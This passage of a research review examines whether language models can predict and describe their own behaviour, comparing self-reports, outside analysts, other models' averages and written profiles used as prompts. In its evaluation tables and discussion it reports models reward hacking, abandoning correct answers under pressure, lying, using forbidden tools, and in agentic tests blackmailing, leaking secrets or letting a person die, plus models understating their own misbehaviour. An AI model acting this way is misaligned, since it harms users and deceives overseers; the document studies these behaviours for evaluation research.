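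The researchers use the shares to rank the evaluations, not as exact values. The shares depend on which models are in the pool. They are also upper limits on what a model could report about itself, since a model may have a stable quirk that it cannot report. The airline figure looks especially unreliable because it rests on only seven test conditions, so chance can easily hide a pattern that the models share.

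### The outside analyst, the target and the other models' average

The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, is not one of the twelve entries. It receives descriptions of conditions with the target's measured rate in each, then predicts the target's rates in conditions it has not seen. The target does the same task with the same information. The last column of the table uses the other models' average rate in each condition as the prediction.

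| Evaluation | Behaviour measured | Target reads its own record | Analyst reads the same record | Other models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Favouring some demographic groups in decisions such as loans | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under rising pressure | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
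| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer after an objection | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| τ² policy | Breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer | 0.15 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| τ² transfer | Handing that customer over to a human | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| MASK | Lying when the system prompt applies pressure | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
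| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting a person die | not run | not run | 0.30 |
| Mean over all scored cases | | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

The analyst scored 0.28 on average and the target 0.19. The difference, 0.10 before rounding, is statistically significant (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), but by the figures in the table, roughly two thirds of it comes from MASK. The analyst and the target scored the same on sycophancy, the behaviour in the running example.

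Claude Sonnet 4 may also just be a better reader than some of the targets. A further experiment, on the data set aside for tuning, controls for this by having the same models read both their own records and others'. Six small models each read their own record and those of the other five, on five evaluations. Their forecasts correlated with the measured rates at 0.24 for their own records and 0.25 for other models' records. This is better evidence than the analyst's lead, and it suggests that a model forecasts no more accurately when the record it reads is its own.

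Knowing the target's name does not seem to have helped the analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, much either. With only the name and no record, its forecasts were still plausible, but they fitted the other models about as well as the named one. It could apparently predict how assistants behave in general, but not much about how, say, Llama 4 Maverick differs from Qwen 3.7 Plus.

The other models' average did far better, scoring 0.53 over all nine evaluations and about 0.55 on the eight that the analyst attempted. It beat the analyst on all eight, although neither was useful on the airline rules. The comparison is uneven because the average uses other models' measured rates in the conditions being forecast, whereas the analyst has only the target's rates in different conditions. For example, to forecast how often a model caves in on astronomy, the average uses the rates at which about eleven other entries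 caved in on astronomy, while the analyst has to work from the target's results in law and chemistry.

For this reason, the study uses the average to separate shared from model-specific behaviour, not as a baseline that other methods must beat. The average is also unavailable in situations where nobody has measured any model, which is where axioms would be most useful. Still, it helps readers interpret a profile's score. The average of other models predicts GPT-5.5's sycophancy across subjects with a correlation of 0.67, without using any of GPT-5.5's outputs, so a profile that reached 0.5 on that evaluation might describe GPT-5.5 less well than its score suggests.

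### Asking about AI agents in general

The target predicted its own rates better when the question included the exact test items (a correlation of 0.24) than when it gave only a description (0.04). Asking the target what capable AI agents in general would do, with the same items, gave a correlation of 0.28. This difference from 0.24 could be chance (the interval runs from 0.10 in favour of the general question to 0.03 in favour of the question about itself). The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted the target's rates better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35.

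Llama 3.3 70B shows the pattern on the sycophancy test. When it was given a description of the test and asked how often it would abandon a correct answer, it predicted 0% for every subject. When it was shown the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its measured behaviour. The average of the other models' measured behaviour had a correlation of 0.37.

Most of the general question's lead came from PropensityBench, where it scored 0.43 and the personal question scored 0.06. The personal question scored higher on both airline evaluations. Those two results are weak evidence because each evaluation had seven conditions, but they are a reason not to replace the personal question with the general one in every case.

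A more direct test of self-knowledge is whether a model's answers fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, for example whether GPT-5.5's answers fit GPT-5.5 better than they fit Gemini. When models could see the exact items, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The tuning data had shown a clear own-model advantage on PropensityBench and Capability. The researchers expected to see it again in the test data but did not, and this was one of their three failed expectations.

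After controlling for the other models' average, the target's item-informed answers still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour (interval 0.05 to 0.20), mainly because of demographic bias and sycophancy. This may reflect some self-knowledge, or the target may be reading the items skilfully and picking up features that the average misses. The results cannot separate these two explanations.

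The general question still addressed the model as "you" when describing the situation, so a model could imagine its own response and report it under another name. To address this, the researchers rewrote the description in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. On the tuning data, the difference between the two subjects was then 0.01 with a bare description and −0.01 with the exact items.

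The most important finding for extractors comes from a smaller experiment, also on the tuning data, in which six models each saw exam questions and predicted how another named model would score. Their predictions matched the predictor's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question seems to prompt a model's own way of answering it, which then affects its prediction for any other model. If the same happens when an extractor reads transcripts, some of what it writes about the target will be true mainly of the extractor. Applying the finding to extractors is a conjecture, since the experiment used exam scores and no written descriptions.

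Frontier models showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge over the smaller ones. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, their correlations from a bare description were 0.02 higher, with an interval of −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

### Answers about oneself are more flattering

Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general changes the level of their forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the general rate when they had only a description, and nine points lower when they saw the items. The gap was largest for reward hacking, at 32 points. On exam performance, where a high rate is desirable, models put their own rate seven points higher. The shift is therefore towards the more flattering answer, which a general habit of giving low numbers would not explain.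 The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the planned comparisons.

Part of the cause may be that models answer "would you" questions with a statement of policy. In an experiment on wording, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI agents in general. More explicit descriptions sometimes made the forecasts worse. Given a vague description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put its own reward hacking at 75% on average, but its forecast fell to zero when the description said that the behaviour meant picking the wrong answer for points.

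Asking models about other agents instead of themselves removes much of the flattery, but they can still misjudge how often a behaviour occurs. When shown the MASK items, models overestimated their own rate of lying by 15 points and that of AI agents in general by 28. An extractor can make the same kind of error, so its description of another model has an advantage over self-report here only if it works from measured behaviour.

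### Watching the target in invented scenarios

Another way to predict a model is to observe its behaviour in similar situations. GPT-5.5 turned each condition's description into 25 scenarios, the target played through each one twice, and a grader counted how often the target showed the behaviour. This was the most expensive method and one of the weakest, with an average correlation of 0.14. When GPT-5.5 was first shown the real test items, which it could imitate or reuse, the correlation was 0.11. The researchers had expected a clear improvement, so this is another of the three failures.

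Agentic misalignment was the exception. Invented scenarios predicted it with a correlation of 0.56, better than the average of other models, but the correlation dropped to 0.27 when GPT-5.5 saw the real prompts. GPT-5.5's copies had the right format, a session with an email inbox, but seldom recreated the pressure that led to harm. Models behaved well in nearly every copy of the scenario in which a person may die, although some had let the person die in up to 85% of runs of the original. Anyone who tests an axiom on new situations invented by a model could have the same problem and conclude that a true axiom is false.

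### The case for privileged access

The contrary view is that a model has better access to facts about itself than any outside reader can have. Binder, Chua and colleagues argued for this view in *Looking Inward* (2024), with an experiment on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models.

Binder and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on 30,000 examples about its own answers. A typical example quotes a prompt, such as a sentence to complete, and asks for the second character of the answer the model would give. The model isn't allowed to write out the answer first. Other examples ask whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that seeks more wealth. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same examples about the first. If the examples contained everything useful for predicting the first model, the second model should predict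 it as well as the first predicts itself, and a stronger model might do better.

On unseen tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. A shortage of examples cannot explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

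Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This fine-tuning included no further questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about.

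*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to this kind of evidence. If two models differ in their training data or in which patterns they learn easily, one may predict its own outputs better because of those differences, without any introspection. The leak between predictor and target in *Strangers to Themselves* shows how this could happen. A model that works out its own answer to a question, and gives that answer as its prediction for any model, will be right about itself more often than about others. Its information about its next output would come from doing the task and need not involve any knowledge of its character.

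Binder and colleagues also found limits to self-prediction. In a test of the running example, they trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o therefore did at least as well as Llama on the behaviour closest to a typical axiom. Models also failed to beat simple guessing on properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. This fits the idea that models predict themselves using an internal simulation that can run only a step or so ahead.

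*Strangers to Themselves* repeated the training on newer models and found the same two results. The table compares each model before and after training. The middle column gives the accuracy of predictions about single answers, and the last column the correlation between the model's statements about its general tendencies and its measured rates.

| Model | Single answers predicted correctly | Correlation for general tendencies |
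|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Training made the models much better at predicting what they would say next, but barely changed their knowledge of how they usually behave. The researchers' interpretation is that the next answer is already forming in the computation a model runs on a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to a report, whereas no single computation contains the rate of a behaviour across many situations. An axiom such as "gives up a correct answer when the user objects" describes such a rate.

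The researchers also trained models directly on their own rates. This improved some self-descriptions but also changed the models' behaviour. Llama's self-reports on demographic bias gained 0.22 in correlation. The other models' average, which uses no data from Llama, also gained 0.13 as a predictor of Llama's behaviour, because Llama had become more like the other models. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from the change in Llama's behaviour.

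### Llama and Qwen explain each other

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) also tests the dispute, but with a benchmark of nine question types about a model's own behaviour. Some ask whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's answer, and others ask how often its output would have a certain feature. The benchmark scores each report by its improvement over a dummy predictor that uses only how often each outcome occurs overall.

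Even frontier models make plain mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. After a short misleading statement was inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. When asked separately whether the insertion would change its answer, each model said no.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate how often its solution to a coding task would call one of Python's built-in functions. It said 92%, reasonably explaining that programmers usually solve the problem this way, but only one of its five solutions called the function. Five samples are few, but a true rate of 92% would almost never produce such a low count.

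Outside observers also have trouble locating these boundaries. To make training data, Zeng and colleagues had an auxiliary model write edits meant to either change or preserve a target model's answer. The edits often didn't have the intended effect, so the researchers tested every edit on the target and sent the failures back for revision.

The researchers tested for privileged access with small models they had trained by reinforcement learning to estimate how likely an edit is to change an answer. Llama explained Qwen's behaviour by answering questions about it, and Qwen did the same for Llama. If models have privileged access to themselves, each should explain its own behaviour better than the other model does. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random selections of the test material.

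The models did not consistently have an advantage in explaining their own behaviour. Qwen, the stronger explainer, could outperform Llama even on Llama's own behaviour. Before training, Qwen3-8B had a skill of 0.108 on the whole benchmark, while Llama 3.1 8B, at −0.007, was no better than the dummy predictor. An own-model advantage did appear between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on the same task. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether the behaviour is its own.

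In Binder and colleagues' results, by contrast, the stronger model predicted the target less accurately than the target predicted itself. The difference is probably due to the question asked. A model can find the second character of its answer by starting to compute the answer. But a single pass is not enough to measure how often an edit would change its answer, because that requires running two prompts many times and comparing the results. The model has to reason about the edit instead, and a more capable outsider can reason better. Most axioms resemble the question about edits. However, these explainers are small, and the study did not repeat the exchange with frontier models.

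### Where an own-model advantage still appears

Two other papers from 2026 give the idea of self-knowledge more support. In one, *Introspective Coupling*, models learned to explain their behaviour on exam questions that came with hints. The training material stayed fixed while the models' behaviour shifted, yet their explanations matched the new behaviour better than the original. This held for Qwen3-8B and four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The result agrees with the experiment in which GPT-4o predicted its changed behaviour, and it fits poorly with the view that such training mainly teaches a model about its former self. However, the study compares how well the explanations match a model's new and original behaviour, so it doesn't show whether another model could have explained the new behaviour equally well.

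*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the stronger evidence. It tests written explanations, so it is closer to axioms than any study of numerical forecasts. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided short cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave, and explained their answers. A predictor then forecast each model's answer to a similar case with at most two details changed, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.

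The explanations raised accuracy for every model. Averaged over five predictors, the gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors. Mayne and colleagues then replaced the model's own explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was consistently more useful, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as a sign of privileged self-knowledge.

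The result is hard to dismiss because it comes from current models and real changes in behaviour. It is compatible with the analyst's results because the two outsiders had different material. The outside explainer in this study shared one answer with the target, whereas the analyst had a record of the target's rates across many conditions. An extractor is in the analyst's position. Mayne and colleagues show that a model's account of a decision it has just made contains information that an outsider's account lacks. Nobody has yet tested whether an outsider could recover that information by reading a few hundred of the model's other decisions.

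Explanations of this kind can also mislead. For 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong forecast after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, with the numbers equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, contradicting a principle that would have made a short, clear and easily tested axiom.

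## Does a model given the written profile behave like the target?

A written profile can be used to make a forecast, as the outside analyst in *Strangers to Themselves* used the numerical record, or it can be put in a receiver's prompt as an instruction.

A profile can help a predictor forecast the target's behaviour but fail to make a receiver behave like the target. Suppose it contains the axiom "gives up a correct answer one time in five when the user objects". A predictor can simply forecast a rate of 20%. A receiver has to produce that rate across conversations, with no record in any one of them of what it did in the others. It might give way every time or never, even though the axiom is exactly right about the target.

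In October 2026, Babu and colleagues tested whether a text about a model can reproduce that model's behaviour when used as instructions. They call this the "quine test", after a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. Most of their texts are self-descriptions, but some are profiles that one model wrote from a record of another model's choices. These profiles are the closest to extracted axioms, although they are written as continuous prose and nobody checked their statements individually.

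### Measuring how alike two models choose

The test has 110 questions, each offering two short options. One pair is "A memorable rounded figure for the headline" and "The exact awkward figure with its decimals intact". Another contrasts a nation that helps its own poorest citizens first with one that sends aid wherever the need is greatest. The model must reply with only the letter A or B.

Babu and colleagues normally asked each question four times, twice with the options in each order. The share of answers that favour a given option is the model's choice rate. To compare the target's rates *p* with a receiver's rates *q* over *N* questions, they used a fidelity score:

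$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{JSD}(p_i, q_i), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. *H* is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice in bits, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain answer. Suppose the target picks the rounded figure three times out of four and the receiver picks it one time out of four. Their average rate is one half, which has an entropy of 1, and each separate rate has an entropy of 0.81. The divergence is therefore 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the fidelity on this question is 0.81.

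The scale is lenient. If the target always picks the rounded figure, a receiver that picks it half the time still scores 0.69, and only a receiver that never picks it scores 0.

A model's answers vary by chance, so even when it is measured twice under the same generic prompt ("You are a helpful assistant."), it scores 0.979 against itself on average. The baseline *B* is the fidelity between the target and a receiver given only the generic prompt. The transfer gain is the receiver's fidelity with the profile in its prompt, minus *B*, so a positive gain means the profile brought the receiver closer to the target.

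### Profiles that another model wrote

The main test of these profiles used DeepSeek V3, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok 4.3, with each model taking a turn as the target, the extractor and the model given the profile. The extractor received the target's usual choice on 90 further questions and wrote a first-person profile of about 500 words. It was told that another system would receive the profile as its system prompt. The third model then read the profile and answered the 110 test questions.

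The profiles made the receivers less like the target. Average fidelity was 0.739, which is 0.124 below the baseline of 0.863. Fidelity fell in all six combinations of target and receiver, and the drop was statistically significant in five. Grok with a profile of DeepSeek scored 0.613, lower than random answers would. Four coin flips per question would average about 0.65 against a target that always gives the same answer to a given question, and more against any other target. With GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same roles, fidelity fell from 0.913 to 0.798.

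One possible explanation is that the extractor was a different model from the target. To check, the researchers gave the target the same record and instructions, without revealing that the choices were its own. Other models that read the target's text scored 0.747. The difference of 0.008 from the original extractor's profiles is well within chance (95% interval −0.017 to 0.033). The target therefore had no detectable advantage in summarising its own record, although it might have drawn on more than the record if it had known the choices were its own.

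Flaws in the record of DeepSeek's answers are a better explanation for much of the loss. The 90 source questions came from a pool of 200 candidates screened on six models. A question passed if at least five of the six gave the same majority answer in both option orders, and all 90 had failed. DeepSeek's answers were tied on 30 of them, and for those the record showed whichever option came first as its choice. A third of the DeepSeek choices that the extractor read therefore reflected only the order of the options, and the extractor had no way to tell.

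Babu and colleagues repeated the test with stable source questions. They split the 110 test questions in two, had models write each profile from one half, left out ties, and tested on the other half. This time the target itself read the profile. It scored 0.846 with another model's profile and 0.852 with one it had written from the same record, up from 0.771 and 0.781 with the unstable questions. The number of source questions also changed, so stability may not account for all of the improvement.

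Even so, these three models score about 0.97 against themselves with only the generic prompt. Giving the target a summary of its own stable choices made it choose less like itself. It matched itself more closely (0.904) when given a description it had written without any record.

The researchers did not give the outsider's improved profiles to a third model, which would have been the most useful test here. They did give other models the profiles that targets had written from stable questions. Those models scored 0.832, a loss of 0.031 that could be chance (interval −0.065 to 0.002). The drop of 0.124 therefore probably overstates how much a profile based on sound observations would lower scores, but there is no sign that such a profile would raise them.

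### What a prompt can carry

These losses would be expected if prompts could hardly change a model's choices. Babu and colleagues tested this with an answer key, a prompt listing the target's choices on the 110 test questions. Receivers with the key scored 0.960, as did the target when it read its own key. The result was nearly the same in two other groups of three models. Receivers do follow a prompt that lists the answers, although copying them requires no generalisation.

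For a second control, the researchers wrote three prose policies of about 150 words each: a cautious outlook that favours human oversight, an exploratory one that values autonomy, and one that weighs only total welfare. The new target was a model working under one of these policies, which also wrote a description of itself while under the policy. Other models then read either the policy or the description.

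The table gives averages for DeepSeek, GLM and Grok. The policy rows use 57 of the 110 questions and a lower baseline, because the policies had moved the targets far from their usual choices.

| Text in the receiver's prompt | Baseline | Fidelity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's profile, from unstable questions | 0.863 | 0.739 | −0.124 |
| Target's own profile, from the same questions | 0.863 | 0.747 | −0.116 |
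| Target's own profile, from stable questions | 0.863 | 0.832 | −0.031 |
| Target's self-description, 500 words, no record | 0.863 | 0.859 | −0.004 |
| Answer key | 0.863 | 0.960 | +0.097 |
| Policy text | 0.68 | 0.87 | +0.198 |
| Self-description written under the policy | 0.68 | 0.86 | +0.185 |

The self-descriptions written under a policy worked almost as well as the policy itself, and the difference of 0.013 could be chance. The same receivers showed no gain on the same 57 questions when they read the targets' ordinary self-descriptions (−0.010). Receivers can therefore adopt preferences from a few hundred words of model-written prose.

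The ordinary profiles' failure is still hard to interpret. A model under a policy can restate the policy from its prompt, whereas an extractor has to infer a pattern from choices. The policy descriptions also started from a lower baseline. They raised fidelity from 0.68 to 0.86, which is about how alike these three models are before they read anything. The control shows that prose can convey a broad outlook, but it doesn't show that prose can convey the finer differences between models that already agree on most questions, which a profile of an ordinary assistant would have to do.

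Ordinary self-descriptions also failed across the wider set of ten models. The average gain was −0.014 at 100 words, −0.018 at 500 and −0.013 at 2,000, so extra length did not help. With the 500-word versions, ten of the 20 pairings of target and receiver got significantly worse and only one improved, DeepSeek with Grok's self-description (+0.065). In a smaller test on DeepSeek, GLM and Grok, the gain was still negative (−0.013) when the models were directly instructed to answer exactly as the described entity would.

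### Receivers move, but mostly sideways

A receiver could fail to behave more like the target because it ignores the description or because it responds to it in the wrong way. Babu and colleagues distinguished between these two causes for the 500-word self-descriptions, but not for the profiles that other models wrote.

Reading the profile shifted the receivers' choice rates by an average of 0.119 per question, compared with 0.094 when they read unrelated prose and 0.044 between two measurements under the generic prompt. The average gap to the target was 0.160, so a shift of this size could close much of the gap if it were in the right direction.

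The receiver's choices mostly shifted in directions other than towards the target. Each model can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its choice rates. The cosine of the angle between the receiver's shift and the direct line to the target was 0.20 (about 78 degrees), where 1 would mean straight towards the target and 0 at right angles to it. Someone who needs to travel ten miles north but walks nine miles at 78 degrees to that line ends up about twelve miles from the destination. In 15 of the 20 pairings, the receiver likewise finished further from the target than it started.

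The choice of which model to describe made little difference to how the model that read the description changed. The reader moved further towards the described model than towards the third model in their group in 46 of 96 cases, where guessing would give 48. The shifts that different models' descriptions caused in the same reader had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, compared with 0.29 with its response to unrelated prose.

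Each receiver thus seems to respond in its own way to reading about an AI's identity, and this general response can hide the effect of the content. Content specific to the target had a small effect, with receivers 0.006 closer to a model after reading its description than after reading another model's. A score from a single receiver cannot separate this effect from the general response, so a test of this kind needs profiles of other models as controls.

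### When the chosen option always comes first

Giving receivers real examples instead of a description did not seem to help. Babu and colleagues gave them 30, 60 or 90 of the target's choices on the rejected questions, without a summary, and the receivers appeared to become less like the target, with average losses of 0.061, 0.087 and 0.060 respectively.

Part of that loss may have come from the layout of the examples. Each line listed the two options, always with the chosen one first, and then gave the target's choice. Receivers picked up the pattern, taking the first option 62.7% of the time after 30 examples, compared with 49.5% under the generic prompt. Because the test presents every question in both orders, favouring the first option pulls the choice rates towards one half. A receiver that always took the first option would score 0.69 on any question where the target always chooses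 the same option, whatever the receiver had learned about the target's preferences.

Randomising the order and using 30 new examples, still from the unstable questions but without ties, only reduced the loss from 0.061 to 0.043. With random order and 50 to 57 examples from stable questions, the loss was 0.008, and the interval (−0.041 to 0.024) includes both modest gains and modest losses. Each correction changed several things at once, so the results do not separate the effect of the layout from that of the unstable questions.

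Option order can also distort other studies of model preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines experiments in which models choose between two texts. A model that always picks the first text scores exactly 0.5, the same as a model with no preference. Across 27 runs, order decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B picked the first text 92% of the time. An extractor given such choices in only one order could easily write an axiom about taste when the model was choosing by position.

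### Can a true profile fail?

Babu and colleagues state that a failed reconstruction does not by itself show that the description is inaccurate. The receiver also has to work out what the description implies for a new question, and act on it to the right degree. A direct way to tell these faults apart would be to ask a predictor to forecast the target's answers from the same profile. If the forecasts were good but the receiver failed, the problem would lie in carrying out the profile. The study's sixteen kinds of condition do not include that comparison.

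Research on human targets suggests the problem is real. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote profiles of people who had played economic games. It scored each behavioural feature from 0 to 10, but only where the record contained direct evidence. A second model then used the profiles to simulate games with new players and new rules.

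Several features made the simulation less accurate than having no profile, even though each score was supported by someone's actual behaviour. Adding more features did not clearly help, since the best single feature did as well as the complete profile. Profiles from one type of game, such as contributing to a shared fund, sometimes made simulations of another type worse.

Na and colleagues also provide the best evidence that profiles can work as instructions. In all three types of game, simulations using the leading one-feature profiles matched human results better than simulations without profiles. This may be partly because the researchers first tested features in simulations and kept the ones that worked. Their measure is also easier to meet in one respect, since it compares the distribution of outcomes across many people rather than matching each simulated player to a particular person.

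In Babu and colleagues' experiment, rewriting the self-descriptions and selecting the version that scored best did not improve fidelity on the test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each description over five rounds, using a list of the questions on which the receiver had differed from the target. In five of six pairings, no rewrite beat the original on the questions used for tuning. In the sixth, where DeepSeek read Grok's description, a rewrite improved fidelity by 0.006 on the tuning questions but turned a gain of 0.065 on the test questions into a loss of 0.104. The tuning questions were the 90 unstable ones, so the rewrites may have been fitted to noise.

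The effect of a sentence also depends on the model that receives it. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute at a time in a persona prompt, such as a person's tolerance for risk, and measured how far the answers shifted. They tested seven small open models, each before and after further training.

For each pair, they estimated how training had changed the effect of 57 attributes, then used that pattern to predict the effects in another pair. In 40 of 42 transfers, the pattern predicted worse than a single multiplier applied to all attributes, even after they adjusted its overall strength. The estimates also transferred poorly when the prompt was reworded, and new estimates beat the old ones in all six pairs tested. In their words, persona effects can be "predictable without being portable". A profile that works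 in one receiver's prompt may therefore need different wording or emphasis to work in another's.

### One-letter answers and steady models

Babu and colleagues' results apply most directly to models that have steady preferences and answer briefly. Of the 22 model configurations they considered, 13 passed their checks, and they admitted one more that had narrowly failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed because its majority choice changed with the order of the options on more than 40% of the pilot questions. They meant their rule for choosing test questions to favour those on which models differ, but every question it rejected had failed on option order.

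The researchers turned reasoning off or minimised it where they could, for speed and cost. A receiver that reasoned about how a question related to its profile before answering might follow the profile more faithfully or exaggerate it. No one has tested either possibility yet.

The format also leaves out most of what behavioural axioms describe. A single-letter answer contains no style, reasoning or response to a user's objection, so the test could not detect whether a receiver had learned to give up "Jupiter" when a user objects. Choices between short options also may not carry over to other work. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured 20 behavioural traits in nine models as they made their own decisions, gave advice and carried out tasks. A model's profile in one setting correlated with its profile in another at 0.76 on average, but the correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. For some models,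 a receiver could therefore match the target's choices well and still give quite different advice.

### Passing for the target in conversation

Another test has the target judge whether an imitation is convincing. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to imitate another. A fresh copy of the imitated model then questioned an unknown partner and judged whether that partner was the imitator or another copy of the same model. In one version, the imitator could first question a copy of the target. It had no written profile and could draw only on that conversation and its prior knowledge.

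Questioning a specimen sometimes made an imitation much better. Claude Opus 4.6 could readily identify Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation of it, but after Gemini had questioned a specimen, Claude could hardly tell the imitation from the real model. Other imitations got worse. Averaged over all targets, Ministral 8B passed for the target 38% of the time without a specimen and 19% of the time with one. Gemini's imitation of Mistral Large also got worse. After reading such cases, Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest that the imitator focuses on local features of one specimen and produces a caricature. Most pairings had only ten trials with a specimen, so the declines for individual pairings are uncertain.

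An imitator could fool Claude in this way by sounding like it while making different decisions. Of the conversations the researchers analysed, 88.5% contained questions about identity, style or similar signs of a particular model, and 62.6% contained questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic or facts. The length of the conversation also matters. When Gemini imitated Claude without a specimen, Claude judged correctly 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% of the time after three or more.

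## How do the extractor's own biases get into the axioms?

An extractor is itself a language model, and its biases can affect every stage of a profile: which prompts the target answers, which answers the extractor picks out, how it fills gaps in the evidence, which words it chooses and how it treats a model it recognises. A judge with the same biases may approve the result. Researchers have shown some of these effects in extraction and others only in judging, and several are still conjecture.

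### Who chooses the prompts

The choice of prompts limits which axioms an extractor can find. It is less clear whether a model that writes the prompts favours other models from the same developer.

*SpecEval* shows how much one model can influence the prompts used to test others. It tests 16 models against written rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts. During the search for prompts, GPT-4.1 generated the scenarios, wrote the prompts, answered them and scored its own answers from 1 to 5. The researchers then kept 20 prompts for each rule, spread evenly across the scores, so the prompts range from those GPT-4.1 rated itself as handling well to those it rated itself as handling badly. They could easily miss situations in which Claude breaks a rule but GPT-4.1 never does.

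Researchers testing model-written questions have found little sign of a family effect, though none of the tests involved extraction. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini write questions about everyday matters and revise them over several rounds to draw biased answers from five smaller models, including one each from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families. Each question had versions that differed only in the user's sex, race or religion. The researchers then put the best questions to nine other models. Bias rates did not differ significantly between same-family and cross-family cases. Grok 4, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, whose families were not used in revising the questions, showed similar patterns to the rest.

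GPT-5-mini wrote every question, so "family" here seems to mean the model that the questions were tuned against. The result suggests that questions developed on one model are not specific to related models, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini overlooks situations in which GPT models do especially badly.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) varied which model wrote the questions in a test where models look for anomalies in a text. Compared with all other models on the same questions, the writer's own family was 0.53 percentage points less accurate when GPT wrote them, 0.24 points less accurate when Gemini did, and 2.00 points more accurate when Claude did. The paper treats all three differences as roughly zero. Even the Claude difference may not be a family advantage, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the most accurate model on the questions that GPT and Gemini wrote.

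What a set of prompts can reveal depends partly on which model they were written to test. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025), questions developed to expose a strong model's weaknesses generally worked on weaker models too. But in a forecasting test, questions aimed at o1-mini were easier than those aimed at much weaker models. An extractor that used only the o1-mini questions could overrate any model that answered them.

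### What strikes the extractor as notable

If a target adds a safety warning to every recipe, an extractor that does the same may leave this out, while one that never does may write "adds unnecessary warnings". An extractor could also make the opposite mistake and attribute its own habits to the target. The exam experiment in *Strangers to Themselves* suggests this, since models' forecasts for another model fitted the forecaster better than the model being forecast. Both effects are conjecture for extraction, and because they work in opposite directions, no simple correction would remove them.

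*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that the threshold for "notable" depends on the instructions. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied 308,210 conversations between users and Claude that called for some subjective judgement. To protect privacy and handle the volume, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the conversations and label the values that the assistant expressed. It produced 3,307 different labels of one to four words each, which are narrower than behavioural axioms but come from the same kind of reading.

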